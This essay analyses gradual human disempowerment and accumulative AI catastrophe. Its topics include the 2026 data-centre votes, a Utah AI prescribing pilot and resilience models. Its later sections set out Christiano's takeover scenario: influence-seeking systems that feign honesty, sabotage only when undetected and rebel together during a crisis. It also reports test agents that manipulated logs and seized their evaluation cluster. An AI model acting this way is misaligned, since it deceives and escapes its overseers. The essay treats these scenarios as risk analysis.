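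Duvenaud explained why such an index is hard to build. Falling rates of sexually transmitted disease could mean that public health has improved or that lonely people spend their lives in virtual reality. Even a seemingly more objective measure, the share of national income going to humans, could one day depend on the outcome of a dispute over whether hybrids of people and machines count as human. Good conditions can also mislead, as when a turkey takes each daily feeding as further evidence that the farmer is on its side.

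*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a narrower index for culture. A country's score is

w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity,

where the weights add up to 1. Production is the share of widely consumed works that people mainly created, and selection is the share of decisions about what to distribute that people made. Participation covers how much people deal with one another and not with AI, and diversity compares the variety of AI-made or AI-selected culture with the country's human culture.

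A combined score can stay the same even when AI takes over much of the selection. With equal weights, scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 give a combined score of 0.55. If the selection score then falls to 0.3 while participation rises to 0.7, the combined score is still 0.55. Each country would also set its own weights, which would make comparisons between countries unreliable. The selection score alone would be more useful than the combined score for detecting agenda control.

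### The votes against data centres

Local votes in 2026 are evidence that people can still restrict AI development. On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Citizens, not elected officials, had started more than half of the measures, and 77 percent of voters rejected data centre development overall, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

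Many of the measures capped electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a limited period. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres outright with 76 and 77 percent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

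Money did not decide these contests. Mother Jones quotes a campaign group, which has an interest in the comparison, as saying that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, backing Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI. Such spending may have more influence between elections than on a ballot question that voters care about. The New Republic reports that prominent AI companies spent millions of dollars on both sides in Ohio races, which could give them access to officials whoever won.

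These results count against the idea that people are losing control without noticing, because members of the public organised dozens of campaigns and won nearly all of them. The results also complicate Duvenaud's prediction, in the interview with Wiblin, that voters would not get to decide matters on which governments felt constrained. He noted that nobody ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons, but measures on AI's physical infrastructure did reach the ballot.

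The victories give voters much less control over AI itself. Residents complained mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and a quieter data centre that paid for its own power might satisfy many of them while automating as many decisions. Developers can also build elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to start operating 38 gigawatts by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review adds that scarcity could raise rents on existing data centres, so the limits may enrich companies that built early.

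Opposition spread beyond local questions. In an NBC exit poll that Engadget cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race after attacking the incumbent as "the face of data centers", and Texas elected a governor who had called for an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Candidates win for many reasons, but legislators who think a colleague lost a seat over the issue have a motive to act nationally, and developers would find it harder to escape national restrictions than local ones by moving.

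### National politics and the courts

In October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). These answers would be surprising if AI had already reshaped culture in its own favour. But the poll doesn't measure whether people can get what they want, which is the central question in disempowerment. If development accelerates despite public opposition, politics may not have caught up yet, or voters may lack the means to slow development.

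The federal government has acted mainly through voluntary agreements. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

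Definite dates make the agreement easier to check than a general promise, since anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't guarantee that the audit will be rigorous. A company could also legally abandon a commitment it finds too burdensome, and it would be more tempted to if its rivals had already done so. The agreement is evidence that the government can still get the main developers to negotiate. It will be clearer whether the government can make them act against their interests once an auditor recommends an expensive delay.

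The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a harder test because neither side gave way. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

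People were in charge throughout this dispute. Officials punished one of the most advanced AI companies, judges disagreed in public, and the company objected through ordinary legal channels. The case gives more reason to worry about which people are in charge. A state with AI that accepts any lawful instruction would depend less on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Removing that influence would leave humans in control but reduce the number of people able to object, which is closer to the concentration of power Davidson fears than to everyone losing control.

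### Staged oversight in Utah

Utah offers a less dramatic example of delegation to AI. A state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

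In the terms of the RAND model, the physician and the AI must at first agree before a patient gets a prescription. After the first 100 patients, the AI can decide alone, and the physician can only correct it later. The AI must choose from a limited list of options set by people, which is the reverse of the usual worry about agenda control.

The early checks are likely to miss rare errors. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, the chance that none occurs is 37 percent among the first 100 patients (0.99^100) and less than 1 percent among 500. If it makes a serious mistake with only one patient in 1,000, the chance that none occurs among 500 is about 61 percent (0.999^500). If none does, only the weekly samples could catch the problem, and by then physicians will have seen hundreds of correct prescriptions in a row and may have stopped reading them closely.

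## Accumulated harms that end in collapse

People can stay in charge of an institution while it becomes less able to withstand a shock. For example, a hospital's managers might be able to overrule its AI at any time but have no paper records, spare medicines or staff who can work without computers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that this kind of weakening could end in an existential catastrophe.

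### Decisive and accumulative risk

Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt, large-scale event, usually a takeover by a superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, society survives many smaller disruptions one at a time, but they leave it so fragile that a modest shock can trigger a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

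In the accumulative hypothesis, daily life gets worse for years before a trigger causes society to collapse. This doesn't require a superintelligence, or an AI with the goal of ending society. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, needs no trigger and could leave people rich.

Kasirzadeh also wants to connect the debate about existential risk with the debate about the harms AI already does, which researchers usually keep apart. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries about extinction were different from the concerns of Timnit Gebru, who studies existing harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, it is a mistake to separate them, because harms such as misinformation and mass surveillance could add up to an existential catastrophe.

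### How a small fault becomes a collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, and describes four stages: perturbation, propagation, cascade and transition. In an invented example, most banks in a country use the same AI model to decide who gets a loan. The perturbation is an update that makes the model slightly underestimate how likely small shops are to repay. Propagation follows because the banks share the model, so shops across the country lose credit in the same week.

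In the cascade stage, the effects grow as shops close, their suppliers lose customers, and the model, which learns from recent bankruptcies, rates borrowers as even riskier. Kasirzadeh distinguishes feedback loops like this one from error cascades, in which one AI system builds on another's mistakes. The last stage is an abrupt transition once the damage passes a threshold. Depositors realise that a bank's borrowers are failing and withdraw their money, and the bank closes within days. Reversing the update early enough would have prevented all this, but doing so after the bank has closed won't reopen it.

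Kasirzadeh applies the same reasoning to the economy, politics and the armed forces. Problems in any one of them can spread to the others. Society may partly recover after each disruption, but its ability to correct itself shrinks as the damage builds up.

### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for five groups of harm: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

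AI assistants manipulate people with propaganda that adapts to each person, and fabricated evidence makes public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a message comes from a friend. Democracies and dictatorships adopt mass surveillance, so citizens censor themselves and stop trusting their governments.

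By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Universal basic income falls short because companies resist the taxes that would fund it. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and automated trading makes markets more volatile. AI systems also invade people's privacy and single some of them out for unfair scrutiny, which widens existing inequalities.

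In this scenario, the collapse begins with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

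Kasirzadeh doesn't specify who launches the cyberattack. The attackers presumably intend it, but they need not want civilisation to collapse. The harms that made civilisation vulnerable came from companies, criminals and governments pursuing ordinary aims. Safety research that only prevented AI systems from forming hostile goals would therefore not address most of this scenario.

The trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, is larger than the hypothesis suggests. It would badly damage a healthy society too, so it counts as modest only if a healthy society would restore power and order afterwards. That is plausible, since people who trust official instructions are easier to organise, but Kasirzadeh doesn't compare how healthy and weakened societies would recover.

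### How much weakness raises the risk

In a simple invented model, a society has resilience R and collapses in any year when the largest shock exceeds R. If the yearly probability of such a shock is e^(−R), a society with a resilience of 7 has a 0.09 percent chance of collapse each year. Halving its resilience to 3.5 raises the yearly chance 33-fold, to 3 percent, and the total risk over 50 years from about 4 percent to 78 percent.

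This result depends on very large shocks being extremely rare. If the probability is instead proportional to 1/R², halving resilience only multiplies the risk by four, so a strong society's risk would rise from the same 0.09 percent to about 0.36 percent. More generally, if the probability is proportional to 1/R^a, halving R multiplies the risk by 2^a.

Many real shocks follow the second pattern, with even smaller values of a. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to study more than 150 cyber incidents that each hit several organisations. Incidents ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare, so a was about 0.74. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) found values from 0.73 to 1.47 at five American electricity companies.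 The estimate in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) implies a value of about 0.53 for deaths in large wars between states. If these patterns held for shocks big enough to end society, halving resilience would multiply the risk by only 1.4 to 2.8.

Large shocks would then seriously endanger strong societies too. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) draws a similar conclusion from about 2,500 years of pandemics, whose death tolls vary so widely that the worst cases matter far more than the typical ones. Fragility would still raise the risk, but would account for less of it.

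None of these records includes a global collapse, so applying them to one is a long extrapolation. People also react to large shocks in ways that limit them. Henderson and colleagues note that during NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, companies switched off their computers before the infection could reach them. They also cite research on COVID-19 in which models that ignored changes in people's behaviour made worse forecasts. A society too distrustful or too dependent on its machines to react like this might suffer more very large shocks and be less able to withstand them. In the model, a change from e^(−R) to exactly 1/R² would raise the yearly risk at a resilience of 7 from 0.09 percent to 2 percent, even if resilience had not fallen.

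AI could also make shocks larger. In the model, doubling the size of every shock has the same effect as halving resilience, whatever pattern the shocks follow, so a rise in the danger would not prove that society had weakened.

### Whether repair keeps pace with damage

So far the model treats resilience as fixed, but people also repair what breaks. They retrain staff, rebuild reserves and pass new laws. How well they do this depends on how much of society still works, so suppose that

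yearly change in R = 0.05 × R × (7 − R) − D,

where D is the damage done each year and the first term is repair. A society at full strength has nothing to repair, and one with no resilience left can't repair anything. In between, repair can offset up to about 0.61 units of damage a year.

| Yearly damage | Resilience settles at | Decline continues once resilience is below | Sudden loss needed to start the decline |
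|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | more than 3 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | more than 1 |
| 0.65 | no stable level | any level | none |

Raising the yearly damage by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6, lowers society's resilience by only one unit, but the sudden loss needed to start an irreversible decline shrinks by two thirds. This smaller loss is the "small push" in the weakened-society argument. At 0.65, the decline starts without any sudden loss. Resilience would take about 60 years to fall from 7 to zero, and for about 40 of those years it would be between 4.5 and 2.5, falling so slowly that people might think it had stabilised.

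*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a similar threshold in a mathematical model where relying on AI instead of exploring for oneself erodes the capacity to adapt. Up to a critical level of AI use, that capacity can stay high, but if the capacity falls below a minimum, it keeps declining. Whole societies might behave differently from the model.

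A weakening society may also collapse with little warning. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes this point about Kasirzadeh's hypothesis in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, with the example of a financial crisis. Banks reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell below a critical level. Waiting for an accident to prompt reform is therefore a poor strategy against accumulated risk.

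Vredenburgh adds that a rule against reckless decisions may not help either, because each decision looks safe by itself. If 1,000 uses of AI each carried an independent 0.01 percent chance of disaster, a cautious regulator might approve all of them, though their combined risk would be about 10 percent. Vredenburgh prefers to test the whole system. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate whether banks could survive a sudden shock, and governments could develop similar tests for society's dependence on AI. Kasirzadeh likewise proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their data. Little of this exists, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested".

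People can also learn to cope with damage by living through it. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates to study 154 population declines in 16 regions over the past 30,000 years. Populations that had suffered more frequent declines withstood later ones better and recovered from them faster. This is evidence against the assumption that repeated shocks only weaken a society. However, the typical decline lasted about a century, which is long enough to change farming methods or move elsewhere. Harms from AI might arrive much faster, and if AI systems handled each crisis, people might learn little from it.

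### Resistance, reform and conflict

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe the feedback that makes harm worse but not the feedback that slows it. In their scenarios almost nobody resists as society moves towards disaster, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Neither movement had much lasting success. But the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI.

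Jedlička published the paper in August 2026, and the votes against data centres three months later fit its argument well. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government can control both AI companies and public debate more tightly. If countries do diverge, damage will probably build up at different rates, and less damaged countries could help the others.

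The criticism of Kasirzadeh is slightly overstated. Her account allows for partial recoveries, and in it citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond by watching them more closely. She doesn't explain why resistance would fail or backfire every time.

Jedlička proposes separating two events that most forecasts treat as one. The technological singularity is a supposed threshold in AI development, such as an intelligence explosion. The "social singularity" is an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect the technological one. It must be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so it goes beyond protest or slow regulation. Similarly, in a bank run, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. With AI, the expectation could instead prevent what people fear, if enough of them act on it. The social singularity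 could therefore come first, and the technological one might never follow. Jedlička also allows that people might ignore the warnings.

This partly answers Vredenburgh's worry about missing warnings, because people who act on expectations don't have to wait for visible failures. But superintelligence is a far more dramatic prospect than a slow loss of spare capacity, and a movement that stopped the largest AI projects might do nothing about hospitals and banks that already depended on weaker systems.

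Conflict can also weaken society. Jedlička imagines a struggle between two political blocs, people who live off the AI industry and people who have lost their work or autonomy to it, and concedes that the struggle might be violent. In the repair model, a campaign that won a law requiring manual backups would increase repair, while sabotage and civil war would add to the damage.

Lawson and Oak (2014) reach a related conclusion in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, using a mathematical model of how states collapse. In the model, groups within a state choose between accepting their position and rebelling at some loss. A little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can cause a sudden collapse once political inequality has built up, and a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data to test this, so the model shows a possible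 mechanism rather than an established pattern. The mechanism would fit Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, in which wealth and surveillance have given a small elite enormous power.

The effect of resistance may therefore depend on when it comes. Early protest can lead to reform while courts and elections still work, but people who rebel after decades of damage may bring down what is left. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. That unrest could be the trigger that the accumulative hypothesis requires. His critique suggests that an unopposed slide into collapse is less likely, but it doesn't rule out a violent collapse.

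### Permanent collapse or severe harm

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This connectedness helps explain how a collapse could reach every continent, but not why it would be permanent. Trade and travel recovered from the pandemic.

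Chin's precedent for a gradual loss of control has the same limitation. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares. Algorithms had spread through the market over years before the crash, which took minutes, so the event fits Kasirzadeh's pattern of a slow build-up and a sudden break. But prices rebounded within half an hour. The connections that spread damage between systems can also help them recover, provided that some of the systems still work.

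Kasirzadeh describes recovery in the 2040 scenario as extremely difficult and irreversible collapse as a real possibility, but the scenario ends with the wars, before anyone has tried to rebuild. To show that the collapse would be permanent, one would need evidence about what the survivors could still grow, make and repair, or a continuing threat that kept them from rebuilding. An AI that exploited the crisis to seize power, as in Bales's polycrisis model, might be such a threat, but the catastrophe would then be one that an AI intended.

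Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, accumulative catastrophic risk, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that need not be existential. The scenario supports this version much better, because manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses all exist today and each could make a long blackout more dangerous. Kasirzadeh says there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but gives no probability for either.

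She does call for computer simulations, which could supply the missing comparison. Researchers could simulate the same attack on the power grid in a healthy society and in one suffering from the five groups of harm, then measure how long each took to restore electricity, food deliveries and public order. A much slower recovery in the second society would support accumulative catastrophic risk. Evidence for permanent collapse would require runs in which the healthy society recovered and the weakened one never did.

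## Cascading failure of automated systems

The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario can happen without any AI intending it. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a breakdown with similar triggers, but some of its AI systems have an interest in no longer obeying people. Afterward, those systems keep control of whatever they were running, which might include power stations, companies and weapons.

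Christiano offered this scenario as an alternative to the stereotype of a single malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He assumes that people already use AI throughout society before anything goes badly wrong. If takeoff is fast, he expects much the same problems to arise inside one AI lab.

### Getting what people can measure

Trial and error works well when people can measure success quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try several messages and keep the one that works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because people can't quickly measure whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task, since AI can try far more strategies than people can.

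Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 60 percent of them. The town tells an AI system to halve the 600 reports. The system could prevent 500 burglaries, or it could make reporting so tedious that residents report only 30 percent. Either way, the police receive 300 reports.

People would notice some of these tricks and choose better measures. Eventually, Christiano argues, society would become too complex for human reasoning, and people would hand the job of spotting tricks and choosing measures to AI systems that also pursue measurable targets. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors who tried to do good with the profits would have advisers who only made them feel they had done good. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Because people really would be getting richer for a while, informed observers could disagree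 about whether anything was wrong.

Christiano made much of the argument for gradual disempowerment six years before Kulveit and colleagues published it. He attributes the loss of control to misaligned AI, however, while they think it could happen even if each AI did what its developer wanted.

In the discussion of the post, Carl Shulman doubted that such a half-controlled world would last. He argued that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use them to build better ones and undo most of the manipulation, and that if people could no longer undo it, they would soon lose almost all control. He could also imagine AI ruling the United States and China while Japan's automated army still obeyed people. Christiano accepted that the half-controlled stage might look quite brief from the outside, but thought it was people's last chance to prevent the disaster.

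### Systems that seek influence

The second half of the post concerns AI systems that try to expand their own influence. Corrupt officials and growth-obsessed companies already do this, and they tend to gain influence unless somebody stops them. Training could unintentionally produce similar AI systems. Developers keep the systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well, because people give successful systems more responsibility.

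Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. It could be common because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few goals match what its developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might already be doing roughly what people want before it is clever enough to gain anything by pretending to. Overall, he finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

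One commenter objected, pointing to an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. The commenter asked why it didn't finish if a system with the wrong goal would naturally behave well to win its developers' trust. Christiano replied that he worried less about systems that work out that influence would serve their goal than about training that happens to select for influence-seeking. The example is also weak evidence about systems that understand their developers, because the game gave the AI no way to learn about them.

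Tests for good behaviour might not solve the problem. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest is the best way for a system to gain influence. Once AI systems can outthink people, people need other AI systems to check them, and those systems may have the same fault. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano now expects people to need AI reviewers soon, because large parts of AI development will become too hard for humans to follow.

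### Why the break would come during a crisis

People and other AI systems can usually stop a single AI system that misbehaves, but a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail at once for related reasons, is much harder to stop. Christiano expects that society will eventually be unable to recover from such a failure. Influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from securing influence after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

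He thinks this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. Suppose people can recover from a correlated failure as long as they can run 30 percent of essential services without AI. They can run 50 percent today, they lose 2 percentage points of this capacity each year, and a war would remove another 15 points. They could then recover from a peacetime failure for the next ten years, but from a wartime failure for only the next two and a half. Between those dates, they would be unable to recover only if the failure happened during a war.

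A crisis can also start the failures. For example, a cyberattack might close a country's main ports. The AI that plans deliveries has never encountered this and sends thousands of lorries to the wrong places. Supermarkets' AI systems respond to empty shelves by ordering far too much of everything, and frightened shoppers make the shortages worse. At this stage every system may be trying to do its job. But an influence-seeking system at a freight company could now lock out its human managers, because nobody has time to investigate.

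The systems could rebel together without agreeing on a plan beforehand. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, compares them to people deciding whether to join a revolt. Rebelling makes sense for each system only if it expects the others to rebel too, because otherwise they would crush the rebellion. In the model Sotala borrowed from Shulman, an AI attacks once its chance of success is high enough, and here that chance depends on how many others take part.

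The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a model of this kind to explain riots. Suppose 100 AI systems run a country's essential services, and one breaks down. Of the other 99, the first two will each stop cooperating once two systems have stopped, the third once three have, the fourth once four have, and so on. In peacetime the breakdown spreads no further, because no system stops cooperating after a single failure. Now suppose a war makes people slower to respond, so that each system stops after one fewer failure. The first two systems then stop as soon as the breakdown occurs, which makes three, and the rest soon follow. A fault that was harmless in peacetime has brought down all 100 systems, which makes it a small push in the sense of the weakened-society argument.

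Richard Ngo objected in the 2019 discussion that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police each other. He argued that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai answered that such failures can happen without much coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century. AI systems might also act early to prevent people from taking back control. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He remained unsure, partly because nobody knows what share of powerful systems would be aligned.

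### Small failures as warnings

An automated company that stole its customers' money would alert people to the danger. But people will also try to prevent such failures, and Christiano points out that if they succeed, they may never see a medium-sized one. Governments might then never accept that expensive precautions were necessary.

Correcting small failures could also change how the systems behave. Suppose an AI system disables a server, and its developers use the incident in training as an example of what not to do. The system might learn never to sabotage anything, or it might learn to sabotage things only when people can't detect or punish it. Both kinds of system would behave identically whenever the developers could check, so both would get the same training score. Christiano did not know which lesson a system was more likely to learn. A system that learned the second would avoid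 minor misbehaviour and wait until it could do something too big for people to reverse.

In the 2023 talk, Christiano also predicted that if the problem was real, researchers would probably see convincing demonstrations of it in the laboratory first. Something close to this has since happened. The talk listed false logs and compromised servers among the ways an AI might hide its errors. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), AI agents cheated in a computer security test by manipulating logs, among other things. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that these agents, which OpenAI was testing, took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. The incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for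 complete control. Models also sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

So people have received a warning while they can still act on it, contrary to the most pessimistic version of Christiano's argument. But they may not act on it. In 2023, Christiano doubted that people would give up language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family.

### What makes this different from an accident

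After a blackout, engineers can concentrate on restoring the power. In Christiano's scenario, which might look similar at first, they would also face capable AI systems that tried to keep their influence and that people probably could not remove. The scenario might also resemble a war between humans, since many people could side with the AI systems.

In an interview with Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people couldn't simply take work back from AI systems. People might have no alternative that worked nearly as well, and the AI systems might have seized control of whatever was needed to replace them. For instance, a government that distrusted the AI collecting its taxes would need another way to collect them, and the order to switch might have to pass through other AI systems.

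People could also lose control without a visible disaster. Generals might give an order and find that the automated army ignored it, and their attempts to respond might fail in the same way. In the interview, Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a rich person whose instructions have no effect and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. He expected violence mainly if people resisted strongly.

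Shulman thought the 2019 post played down this violence. Its wording had led a Vox journalist to conclude that no robot armies would seize control, although any effective army would by then consist of robots. Christiano agreed that the phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he expected people to lose before robots could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a straightforward war. Unity and stability would therefore delay the problem without solving it. This is close to the weakened-society argument, since AI systems that a united society could still defeat might win during a crisis.

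Dai also objected more broadly that one vivid story could make readers forget the other ways AI might cause a disaster. For example, AI propaganda might leave people effectively insane, or AI systems might cooperate so well that human organisations could not compete. Christiano replied that he was describing only what happens if alignment fails while the world otherwise carries on as usual. He considered some of Dai's examples separate problems and said that others, such as war, would worsen the problem he was describing.

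Another reader later became less confident in the scenario because it was so vague. The post doesn't specify whether the AI systems would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, or how closely they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time, so it doesn't explain how to distinguish a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one.

Christiano has since become more worried. Infobae reports that in September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. In November he called the risk of a takeover within three years "high" and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after one. These judgements cover every route to a takeover, so they don't show how likely he thinks a cascade is.

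### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Christiano said in 2023 that people would probably be fine if every system trained by deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned against them at once. His scenario concerns a society more dependent on AI. Failures of ordinary software can still show how quickly a shared fault spreads and how well people recover when nothing is working against them.

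On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update that made Windows computers crash. The software expected 20 pieces of data, the update supplied 21, and CrowdStrike's checks missed the mismatch. The company sent the update to customers everywhere at once, rather than to a small group first, so it had no early warning of the crashes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres.

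Shared software makes such coincidences far more likely. If ten hospitals had unrelated computer systems that each failed on one day in 100, all ten would fail on the same day about once in 10^20 days. If they shared one security program that failed on one day in 10,000, all ten would fail together about once every 27 years.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Staff often had to restart them one by one in a special mode and delete a file. If repairing each of the 8.5 million computers took 15 minutes, the work would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a year for 1,000 people. CrowdStrike said that about 97 percent of the Windows computers running its software were back online by 25 July. Delta Air Lines needed about five days to restore normal service and cancelled around 7,000 flights.

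The failure supports Christiano's claim that thousands of organisations can lose essential systems at once. It is much weaker evidence for his claim about recovery, because people found the cause within hours, they could reach the machines, and the software did not hinder them. Recovery still took days, even though the repair was simple.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations suffered outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) gives these causes for five of the outages.

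| Organisation | What failed | Published cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other workplace tools | Hidden defect in a network fix, exposed during a server upgrade |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Air traffic communications and radar links | Network malfunction |
| JPMorgan Chase | Payments and transfers | Software bug |
| Apple | App Store, Apple Music and customer support | Internal update |
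| National Security Agency | Internal network for classified information | Security patch |

No evidence linked the outages to one another or to an attack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused the disruption to its services. TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) cites an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan, which found that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. Senator Josh Hawley said that if the timing was a coincidence, it was the greatest in history (The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*), but he offered no evidence of a connection.

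The failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spread furthest from a small cause. On 13 November a contractor replacing copper lines with optical fibre installed a new router at a radio site in Arkansas. The router had a broadcast setting switched on, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *US aviation authority pauses installation of gear tied to messy flight halt*. The network then received about 1,000 connection requests every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed 25-year-old routers across the country. Communications and radar feeds became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes at high altitude.

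The FAA halted departures nationwide at about 3:54 p.m. Eastern Time and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. It was the longest such halt since the attacks of September 2001, according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026). Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though some for other reasons. Two days later they still cancelled or delayed more than 11,500, according to Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*. Engineers controlled the fault in under five hours, but the disruption lasted for days because planes and crews were in the wrong places.

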